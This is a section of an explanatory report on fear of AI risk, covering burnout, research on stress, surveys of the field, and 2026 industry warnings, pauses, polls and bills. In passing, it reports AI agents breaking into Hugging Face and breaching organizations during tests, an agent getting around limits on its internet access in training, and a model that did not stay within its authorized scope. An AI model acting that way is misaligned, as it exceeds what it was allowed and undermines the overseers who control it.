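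In a June 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-help site ClearerThinking.org, argued that fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and that nobody can stay in that state for years without damaging their health and judgment. He calls this pattern "boom and bust". He compared it to athletic training, where even an Olympic athlete who cares only about winning takes days off, because the body needs to recover to get stronger. The analogy is reasonable, but it also helps promote Greenberg's book of psychological techniques, which was published the day the interview came out.

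### People who expect the worst and still advise calm

Much of the advice to relax comes from people who think the danger is very large. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) thinks advanced AI would very likely wipe out everything of value unless people first solve some extremely hard problems. He still tells readers to save for retirement, have children if they want them, and avoid debts they don't expect to repay.

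Mowshowitz reasons mostly from uncertainty. A loan due in 2033 helps a borrower only if the world ends before then, and since it may not, she still has to prepare to repay it. Employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, reportedly saved nothing for retirement because they expected to die before they reached it. Mowshowitz thinks this may not have been crazy, given how near the Cold War came to disaster, but most of them must have regretted it. He also thinks that living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month and then starts to feel empty. Even under the most pessimistic forecasts, people who live this way would have enough years left to face the consequences.

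Mowshowitz also noticed the opposite error, where many people who hear about AI risk put it out of their minds and live as if they had never heard of it. These people do nothing to help, but he thinks there are much worse responses, since they at least avoid despair and don't rush into jobs that make the problem worse.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, wants more people to demand a pause, but she has written that freaking out about AI sabotages the efforts most likely to help. In her view, inflated urgency may get a little more work out of people in the short term, but it burns them out and repels outsiders, to whom it sounds like a street preacher shouting about the apocalypse. She also thinks it leads to bad planning, because people who think only about the deadline stop asking when they have the best chance to intervene.

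Elmore believes that many people in AI safety have pushed their estimates of doom above 90% because they are libertarians who feel they need near-certainty before telling a company what it can't build. She thinks a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a pause. One reader replied that in years of following the field he had often heard people say that even a 1% or 10% chance was reason enough, and he did not recognize the people she described. Her explanation for the high estimates may therefore be wrong, but she is still right that someone who thinks 5% is enough has no reason to frighten herself into believing 90%.

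She also gives a rare first-hand account of how chronic alarm can change a forecast. In 2023 she put the chance of the worst outcomes at 20–40%, and her sense of it later rose to about 60%. She attributed some of the increase to progress in AI and to politics, but most of it to having felt scared and powerless every day in between. If she told an audience 60%, she would not be exaggerating in the sense used here, because she would be reporting what she believed, but the figure would partly reflect her prolonged fear. This is one person's account, and she could be mistaken about the cause. If others have had the same experience without noticing it, the community's estimates are too high by an unknown amount.

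*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) takes this suspicion much further. Its writer thinks the danger is real but that the desperate tone of the discussion comes from something else, possibly old emotional pain that people express by describing the world as terrifying. When such people meet, they confirm one another's horror. This feels like being heard but doesn't comfort them, so they describe the danger in even worse terms. The writer's father had a simpler theory, that people who can't face their own deaths project that fear onto the world.

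The essay also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on this psychology. It makes sense to frighten people in a burning house, because they can run out. If the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades and nobody knows how to stop it, frightening them exhausts them without reducing the danger. The writer thinks people concerned about AI have been frightening others into action for about two decades, and that this has encouraged contempt for outsiders and a willingness to let the ends justify the means.

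The writer proposed that people decide now to reconsider the whole approach in January 2028 if the situation still felt "basically like it does today". The first person to reply pointed out that most people with short forecasts thought the critical period would be around 2032 to 2037. They did not expect anything terrible by 2028, so a quiet 2028 would be little evidence against their forecasts. A better test would be for people to write down now what they expect to see by a given date, and later check those predictions instead of their mood.

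The claim about hidden pain is hard to test, as its author admits. When an earlier LessWrong essay made a similar argument, some readers said it described them exactly, while others said they felt nothing of the kind and still expected AI to destroy humanity. One reader knew two environmentalists whose despair about the planet seemed to hide an untreated anxiety disorder. Another objected that the argument could be aimed at anyone who cares about anything. Both readers could be right. Whether someone's fear started in childhood doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous, but it matters to someone deciding whether to look for a therapist or a new job.

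### The case for feeling more

Some people have the opposite worry, that those who feel too little will say they believe in the danger without meaning it. Someone who calmly agrees that everyone may die, and then goes back to an unrelated job, may not really believe it. Sotala's critic had something like this in mind when asking what a journalist would think of calmness videos.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a careful version of this point in a reply to Salamon. He liked her essay but thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite, that they were asking too little of themselves and could do much harder things without breaking down. He was wary of writing that associates not worrying with attractive words such as "healthy" and "grounded" without arguing that the danger is small. Dying because of AI felt as real to him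 as dying of a gunshot wound, and he did not want to treat it as separate from ordinary life.

Salamon answered that she had also seen a lot of lip service, which she called "belief in belief". People think they ought to believe that some safety project helps, and say so, without expecting it to. But in her experience, this lip service could come from sacrificing too much. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, because she expected powerful AI soon and thought she could help. She examined her feelings about the decision and consulted friends, and the decision seemed to be working. Some time later she found it hard to care about anything and easy to go through the motions of trying. She came to suspect that the decision was the cause.

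Both sides think people can repeat beliefs that don't move them, but they disagree about what would help. If the cause is too little fear, a vivid warning may help. If people have given up what they most wanted and gone numb, more fear will make the problem worse. Salamon's account is a single case, and she could not be sure of the cause, but it is a reason to doubt that visible sacrifice shows sincere belief.

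Strong feeling is also a poor test of belief because people's temperaments differ. One LessWrong reader, worried about not being alarmed enough, pictured the end of the world to test whether their belief was sincere, and felt a calm sadness. The reader concluded that fight-or-flight makes sense for threats that arrive within minutes, so its absence proved nothing. In *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, a writer who thinks the danger is small claims to be so detached that they probably wouldn't panic even if an asteroid were heading for Earth. The writer is grateful that other people do panic, provided they do so productively, because civilization needs some people to raise problems and others to say when things will be all right. If so, a movement needs some of its members to be alarmed, but not all of them all the time.

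That writer complained about crisis fatigue. People hear about so many emergencies that they ignore any new one unless it seems plausible, serious and possible to avert. The post therefore proposes giving the public the impression that the chance of doom is above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if people do. The second condition is close to what psychologists call response efficacy. A commenter replied that there need not be any reason for optimism, and that many hopeful proposals had failed on their merits. The post had asked pessimists to be truthful, so the writer and the commenter disagree less about honesty than about how many of those proposals are worth reconsidering.

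### What stress and anxiety do to thinking

Safety research depends heavily on working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and also needs cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or ways of looking at a problem). Psychologists have tested how stress affects both.

*The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined the results of experiments on acute stress. In a typical experiment, some participants give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water, and then everyone does the same mental tasks. Stress lowered working memory scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, which put the average stressed participant below about 58% of the unstressed participants. It lowered cognitive flexibility scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, which put the average stressed participant below about 62%. On tests of inhibition,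 stress made people worse at ignoring distractions but better at stopping themselves from acting.

The experimenters decided who would be stressed, so stress itself caused these effects. But the effects are small on average and come from very different experiments, and a published commentary questioned whether it made sense to combine them. The stress hormones involved seem to help at moderate levels and hurt at very low or high ones, so a mild fright might do no harm.

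The results apply only to acute stress, which is supposed to be the useful kind. They suggest that people who have just had a fright are somewhat worse at weighing alternatives until the stress passes. This fits the view in the LessWrong reply that people should get scared once and then calm down enough to think. It is also a reason for legislators not to write an AI law in the week after an incident.

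The nearest evidence on chronic alarm comes from studies of anxious people. In 2016 the psychologist Tim Moran combined 177 samples with 22,061 participants and found that more anxious people scored about 0.33 standard deviations lower on tests of working memory. One explanation is that worry is a kind of silent speech, which takes up the same mental capacity as the task. *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention* (Spalding and Nicholls, 2021) reports that Moran found consistent effects on memory for words and locations but not on purely visual memory, which few studies have tested. If that explanation is right, worry would interfere with following arguments in words, which is much of a researcher's work.

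But this finding is only a correlation. Anxiety could weaken memory, struggling with mental tasks could make people anxious, or poor sleep could cause both. When a study sorted people into several levels of anxiety, Moran compared only the highest and lowest groups, which makes the difference look larger than it would between neighboring groups. The participants were anxious about many things, and very few were anxious about AI.

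Differences in memory test scores may also matter little in real work. Brumariu and colleagues combined studies of anxiety and academic achievement, the closest thing in this literature to a measure of output, and found a correlation of −0.06. That is roughly a third as strong as the correlation Moran found between anxiety and working memory, and it means anxiety accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in achievement. The correlation was a little stronger for mathematics (−0.09) and close to zero for science. Perhaps anxious students make up for worse concentration by studying harder. If anxious researchers do the same, their output might stay steady for a long time before they burn out.

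### How people in the field say they are doing

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and related causes. He told 80,000 Hours that between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. Very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. But the median respondent chose six difficulties from a list, 52% said psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

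| Difficulty | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The figures are rough. Even a random sample of 80 answers would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and people with difficulties may have been more willing to answer. The survey also covered people who work on factory farming, who presumably worry about different things. Still, the results fit the description of chronic strain better than that of panic, since people mostly kept working but could not stop thinking about it.

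Fear of AI may not be the main cause of this distress. Fear of death ranked far below imposter syndrome, which is common in competitive jobs. In Nature's international survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, a slightly larger share than in Greenberg's survey. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum made this comparison, another reader objected that young academics are badly paid and insecure while AI safety is well funded, so similar distress must have a different cause. The first replied that much of AI safety also relies on fellowships lasting a few months. Among 647 people who had completed such fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. If job insecurity causes most of the distress, longer contracts would relieve it, and calmer messages about AI would do little.

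*2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* is based on 352 responses from members of the effective altruism movement, and found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems. But the survey was aimed at people who already struggled with their mental health, so it can't show how common such problems are in the movement. *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* reports patterns that are highly specific to people in the field, but it was written by a psychotherapist, who necessarily meets those who have sought help. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* maintains that the movement appears to be good for many members, and that every occupation has its own risks. The organization has an obvious interest in saying so, but a sense of purpose and like-minded friends do help many people. Rodriguez remembered a kind of high when she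 first came to believe in existential risk, and the therapists she consulted had heard the same from clients.

### When distress leads to action

Fear may be unpleasant and still move people to act. In his interview with Rodriguez, Greenberg recalled that his grandfather feared the Nazis would take over the world and went to fight them. He thinks people have faced such dangers throughout history, and that some found ways to act while others let fear disable them.

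The household survey about "The Day After" found that people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war but were more likely to say they would try. It could not show whether they kept going, because someone in her first month of activism and someone about to give up after five years could give the same answers.

The effect of alarm may depend on the kind of distress it causes. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that despair about AI makes people withdraw and wait, whereas moral outrage at AI companies brings them together. He thought effective altruists try too hard to avoid anger, which leaves them with little except despair. He based his argument on how social primates respond to shared threats, not on data about activists. He conceded that anger also divides people into tribes, makes them less objective and can motivate violence. Another contributor thought people should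 choose truth over motivation when the two conflict.

Having something to do may also reduce distress. Some people in Greenberg's survey said that starting concrete work had made them less anxious, which fits the psychologists' finding that frightened people need a remedy they can carry out. But they may have felt able to start only once they already felt better. If the work did reduce their anxiety, a campaign that gives its supporters regular tasks would do them less harm than one that only sends them bad news.

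To help people decide how much fear they want, Greenberg asks them to imagine a dial that controls it. Rodriguez had thought that intense fear was the correct response to the facts, but she realized she would turn the dial a long way down, though not to zero. Greenberg doesn't think the usual therapist's exercise of weighing the evidence for a worry helps here, because these people have weighed it and still think the danger is real. They can instead question whether staying frightened helps them do anything about the danger.

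Much less is known about the rest of the public. People Matters' *Employee distress driven by AI involvement in workplace* describes a survey of 1,000 full-time employees of American companies with more than 250 workers. Nearly seven in ten expected AI to cause layoffs within three years, and almost half feared losing their own jobs to it. The company behind the survey, Modern Health, sells mental health services to employers. The survey asked about jobs, so it provides little evidence of how many people lose sleep over extinction. Polls that ask whether people are concerned about extinction don't measure this either, because people can be concerned without losing sleep.

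### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have measured whether alarmed AI safety researchers produce more or less than calm ones. People on both sides argue from personal accounts, surveys in which people rate their own effectiveness, and experiments on other kinds of stress.

One forum writer asked an AI model to estimate how much work the AI safety field loses to poor mental health, and the estimate was 6–7%, with a range of 3–13%. This is a guess, and it covers every cause of distress, not just alarm. By a 2025 estimate, organizations devoted to AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers, so a 6.5% loss would equal the work of about 70 of them. If alarm caused the whole loss but also brought in 80 equally strained recruits, the field would gain slightly more work than it lost.

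A reader of that estimate pointed out that believing the stakes are enormous makes people anxious and also makes them change careers and work hard. Comparing anxious researchers with calm ones would therefore mix up the effect of anxiety with the effect of that belief.

An experiment could avoid the problem. One organization already offers free group therapy to people in effective altruism, and plans to recruit more of them from AI safety. Its operations lead says earlier courses suggest a gain of four to eight productive hours a week, but there was no comparison group, so some of that gain could be from people recovering on their own. If the organization had more applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery, then track both groups for a year or two, recording their hours, their finished work and who left the field. If Greenberg is right, the people who became calmer should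 get more done and stay longer, but if fear keeps people working, some of them should leave.

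## The warnings from inside the AI companies in 2026

For years, many of the people who built AI said little in public about their fear of it. In 2026 more of them spoke out, with employees and then chief executives saying that their industry was moving too fast, and two leading companies stopped some of their work. AI systems had also caused serious incidents that summer, so separating the effects of the warnings from those of the incidents takes some care.

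### What happened between June and December

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI |
| July | The public learns that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face; employees of AI companies publish a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic suspend some training |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
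| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 23 September | Two members of Congress propose a ban on superintelligence |
| 25 September | The United States announces a dialogue with China on AI |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six technology executives sign a White House accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
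| Late November | Alexandr Wang of Meta warns that people could lose control of AI |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second essay, and OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence |

Few people in the spring expected that news organizations around the world would soon be reporting on the risk of human extinction from AI again. Three months before that coverage, the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a pause, criticized Anthropic's June statement for reviving the idea. The group thought most people who had predicted extinction had by then retreated to predicting mass unemployment.

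In September, Amodei adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter and linked to the letter's website. But Coxon, who had helped to train AI models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, drew the most attention. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). He also cited a chance of more than 10% that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this seemed not unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate.

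Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Four days after the resignation, he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, although the Hugging Face attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

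He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

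The heads of three rival companies responded favorably. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed toward the right path, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding new abilities while research continued would not be a capabilities pause.

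On a Sunday in late November, Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. He urged the industry to depart from its default path but asked for almost nothing specific. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that he was implicitly reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the proof. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down, or that governments should make it do so.

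### The reasons companies gave for stopping

The two companies stopped or delayed work on at least five occasions after the Hugging Face attack.

| Month and company | What the company stopped or delayed | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Incident |
| August, Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Incident |
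| September, OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident |
| September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Test result |
| November, Anthropic | Training of its next model, for six weeks | Precaution |

OpenAI announced its August pause while it was tightening its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic described its own pause in a post on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations during tests. Both pauses came before Coxon resigned, so the uproar over his warning can't have caused them.

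OpenAI attributed its September pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training. *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's 30 November statement, describes the pause's purpose more generally as safety and security work, undertaken "at a real competitive cost". The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving the model kept it from customers but did not by itself stop OpenAI from building a more capable one.

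The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the November delay proactive and said no incident had caused it. The delay is therefore the best candidate for a pause that resulted from argument rather than from something going wrong, although Amodei's argument relied heavily on the events of the summer.

None of the companies named public pressure as a reason, but they might not have admitted it, since executives would rather seem careful than forced to act. Pressure could also have worked indirectly. Investors may have accepted a delay more easily once millions of people had read that AI companies were gambling with their lives. But the dates and the stated reasons both suggest that the incidents were the main cause.

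The companies did not coordinate a pause. OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A developer in the two-developer game described earlier has the same problem when it takes the danger seriously but doesn't know how likely its rival is to stop. The companies came closest to acting together when they promised to admit evaluators, a promise OpenAI matched within a day. Evaluators could eventually give the companies some confidence in one another, because they would see whether each company was keeping its commitments.

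In that game, a developer never gains by pausing alone, yet these companies did so for several weeks. One likely explanation is that the game treats a catastrophe as everyone's loss, whereas a company suffers most when its own models misbehave. On his Substack, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of the consequences for OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. An advocacy group sued the company, California's attorney general subpoenaed it, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both it and Anthropic. Short pauses also set a company back much less than long ones, so its willingness to stop for two weeks is weak evidence that it would stop for two years.

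A longer coordinated pause also faces a legal obstacle. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of cooperation between companies would need government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to slow down could look like that. Even companies that trusted one another might therefore need an exemption first.

### How much slower

By the end of November, both companies had made their proposals more definite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He wanted laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed at which AI improves itself, and pace progress at the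 frontier. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help develop better ones.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) found the slowdown Amodei offered so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to an offer to slow to 50. He now thought an offer to slow to 85 was a more accurate comparison, and that the driver ought to stop.

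Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, well short of the extra year that Amodei had said could make a great difference. Gaining a year would take 26 waits. In Anthropic's defense, Amodei presented the wait as a small first step that might be extended, and a company that waits alone for a year may no longer be at the frontier when it resumes.

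OpenAI's proposal is closer to the conditional pause discussed earlier. OpenAI wants limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and wants companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Before passing the first threshold, a company would have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

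This avoids the main weakness of a fixed limit on computing power. But the companies would have to agree on the test text, the thresholds, and who checks the results. OpenAI also insists in the same statement that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Both companies have accepted that the danger may require them to slow down, but neither has agreed to stop.

### Whether it was a preference cascade

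Mowshowitz describes the autumn as a preference cascade among people in the industry who had kept their worries private.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Ten employees all privately want AI to slow down. One will say so whatever the others do, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. If the second employee were slightly more cautious and also waited for two colleagues, only the first would speak, even though a survey of the employees' private opinions would find the same result in both cases.

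The example suggests why nobody predicted the effect of Coxon's resignation, and why a company that makes a few people more hesitant may silence many others. It also helps in judging the claim, because a cascade requires that people already held their views before September and spoke up because others had. If they changed their minds because of the Hugging Face attack, they were responding to evidence instead.

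Altman's response fits a cascade well. He wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, but he endorsed it publicly only after Amodei did. The resignations may also fit. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He apparently thought so while still doing the work, though he might have left even if Coxon had stayed.

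Amodei does not fit, by his own account. He wrote that new evidence had convinced him over the previous few months. But Anthropic had already said in June that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, so he was at most extending a view his company had published.

Lawmakers also seem to have been learning about the danger rather than admitting to fears they already had. Nate Soares told New York magazine that he used to struggle to get their attention. That September, at least six members of Congress joined a meeting he had planned with one representative, and they asked questions such as how much time was left. He thought they were asking for the first time. Mowshowitz quotes an observer at a Senate hearing on rogue AI who was surprised by how much the senators knew about the Hugging Face attack. One senator asked whether they should simply make recursive self-improvement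 illegal. But the senators mostly discussed loss of control and serious damage, not extinction.

Mowshowitz says that one of the representatives, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, had come to take extinction seriously by reading the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, so he was ready to act when the attack and the resignation came. If this is typical, raising the alarm may have some of its effect slowly, by preparing a few people to interpret a later incident. A poll taken soon after the book's publication would not have detected that effect.

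The cascade is also incomplete. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, published interviews in which current and former laboratory employees, mostly former, gave their personal views on extinction. Mowshowitz explains that current employees are discouraged from discussing it, mainly by workplace culture but sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

### What voters thought, and how much they cared

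| View | Poll | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | NBC, March 2026 | 57% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to threaten humanity's survival | David Shor, autumn 2026 | 64% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years | David Shor, autumn 2026 | 80% |

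SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the YouGov figure, which comes from a survey of 1,770 adults. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* gives the NBC figure, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) gives the AP-NORC result. Shor, a Democratic pollster, posted his figures on social media, where Mowshowitz found them.

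The eleven-point gap between the two figures on human survival does not show a rise in concern, because "threaten" is weaker than "destroy" and different pollsters asked the questions. The belief that AI is moving too fast does seem to have spread, since Anthis and colleagues found that only 49% of Americans held it in 2023. But a majority already thought in October 2025 that AI might destroy humanity, so the idea was not new to the public when Coxon raised it.

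Support for slowing down may not have grown much either. The betting site Polymarket said that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, but did not name the pollster. In 2023, about seven in ten had backed a six-month pause or regulation to slow AI down. If the newer figure is sound, the events of 2026 added at most about ten points to a majority that had achieved little since 2023.

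The larger change was in the salience of AI. After Coxon's resignation, Shor reported that it had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. He also found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even among people who had first been reminded of the risk from China. When asked where AI ranked among voters' concerns, Shor said it was 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

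Even after the steepest rise he had measured, voters ranked 21 other issues above AI. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the trend, agreed that salience was still low. The October 2025 survey suggests how people can hold an alarming belief without giving it much priority. Most respondents thought AI might destroy humanity, but 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections that seems to conflict with Shor's ranking. More than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. AI may have kept growing in importance to voters in the weeks before the election. But voters in the exit poll could say that AI weighed heavily and say the same about prices, health care and immigration, whereas a ranking compares issues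 with one another. The poll question also combined AI with data centers, which people may oppose because of noise or electricity bills.

Voters could act against data centers locally. Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate in December that 46 of 47 communities had voted to halt or limit data center construction, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Those voters had a specific remedy and could expect it to work in their own town, and the psychological research found this combination most effective. But a company that can't build in one county can usually build in another, so such votes may make AI more expensive without stopping it.

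### What governments did

The strongest bill came two weeks after Coxon's resignation. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describe legislation to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal AI department. The pause would last until federal safety rules were in place. This partly addresses the fear that a pause would never end, although the bill's opponents in Congress could prolong the pause by blocking the rules.

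Republicans controlled Congress until the end of the year. The Democrats' victory improved the bill's chances, but not by enough to pass it without Republican votes. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported a pause, overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

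Not all Democrats want a pause. AP reported in December that the leading proposals in Congress were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also wanted to require a "kill switch" for use in a breach. Lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state law. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take away some of their authority.

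President Trump has been the main obstacle. He vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, which he regards as vital to international competition and the stock market. On 29 September he signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary and does not commit any company to pause. Trump has described his approach as "self-policing".

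The accord still has some value for coordination, because six rivals publicly accepted the same kind of oversight. Amodei counted it as support for his first step. The dialogue with China, which followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, may help with his third step. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help each learn what worries the other. But as in the nuclear case, communication between rivals is much less than an agreement to stop.

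One of the newest campaigns directly copies the nuclear freeze. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good laws. He also thought that people who want AI left alone already knew their position was untenable, and that it would collapse suddenly. As the campaign's director, he has an obvious reason to predict another cascade.

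### The backlash

Some critics objected to alarm well before the summer. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, written in about March, the prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2026) accused a coalition of opponents of looking for whichever message would turn people against AI. He said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to organizations that survey the public and then campaign on jobs or children because those subjects poll better. He also accused large AI companies of exaggerating dangers so that governments would restrict free models that compete with theirs.

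This is a fair challenge to Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to begin with jobs and children. It is also close to Leahy and Gabe's complaint that safety advocates hide their real views, although Leahy and Gabe want the opposite policy. Ng warned that unfounded fear can kill. He blames overblown concerns about the safety of nuclear power for millions of premature deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. He judged the public mood less well. He thought his side had beaten back the argument about extinction, but six months later it was the subject of congressional bills.

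After Coxon resigned, critics questioned the credibility of the people giving the warnings. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) argued that "some people are just crazy" and that the public should treat the frontier AI community as fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong. In an example of the cry-wolf effect, Sharp pointed to earlier warnings: Amodei had been at OpenAI in 2019 when the company judged GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and he had since predicted that AI might soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs.

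Sharp's more specific arguments deserve more attention. He doubted that an AI system could easily make a biological weapon, noted that launching nuclear weapons normally requires several people, and observed that banks keep backups disconnected from any network. These are good reasons to discount some of the more detailed stories about how AI might cause a disaster, but they are weaker against Amodei's wider point that the same misbehavior would do more harm in a more capable system.

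By October, according to Mowshowitz, the main tactic against the cascade was to attack everyone associated with AI safety, above all effective altruists. He thought the aim was negative polarization, in which people reject an idea because they dislike those who hold it. Mowshowitz is a partisan in this dispute, so his account of his opponents' motives needs some caution. There is little sign of negative polarization so far. Shor found support for government action in both parties, and AP reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down.

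Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argued that the attention itself did harm, because people who blindly believe warnings of extinction miss real risks such as economic upheaval. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence that this happens to individual readers. Shor's figures fit their result, since more of his respondents expected job losses than a threat to survival.

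Two days after Amodei's essay, Gardels (2026) raised a different problem in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. An executive who admits a danger may hope to seem trustworthy, but the public may conclude that things must be bad if even he admits it. This is plausible, because people usually give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. Shor's data can't test it, because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came four days apart and nobody can say which made voters more anxious.

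Gardels's own essay shows one way anxiety can grow. He wrote that Amodei had acknowledged that humans were losing control over the latest models, but in the passage he quotes, Amodei wrote only that self-improving AI could outrun human control if left unchecked. Greater anxiety would be a bad result for a company that wanted to reassure its customers, but people who want a pause need voters to care more.

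### The marketing charge and the replies to it

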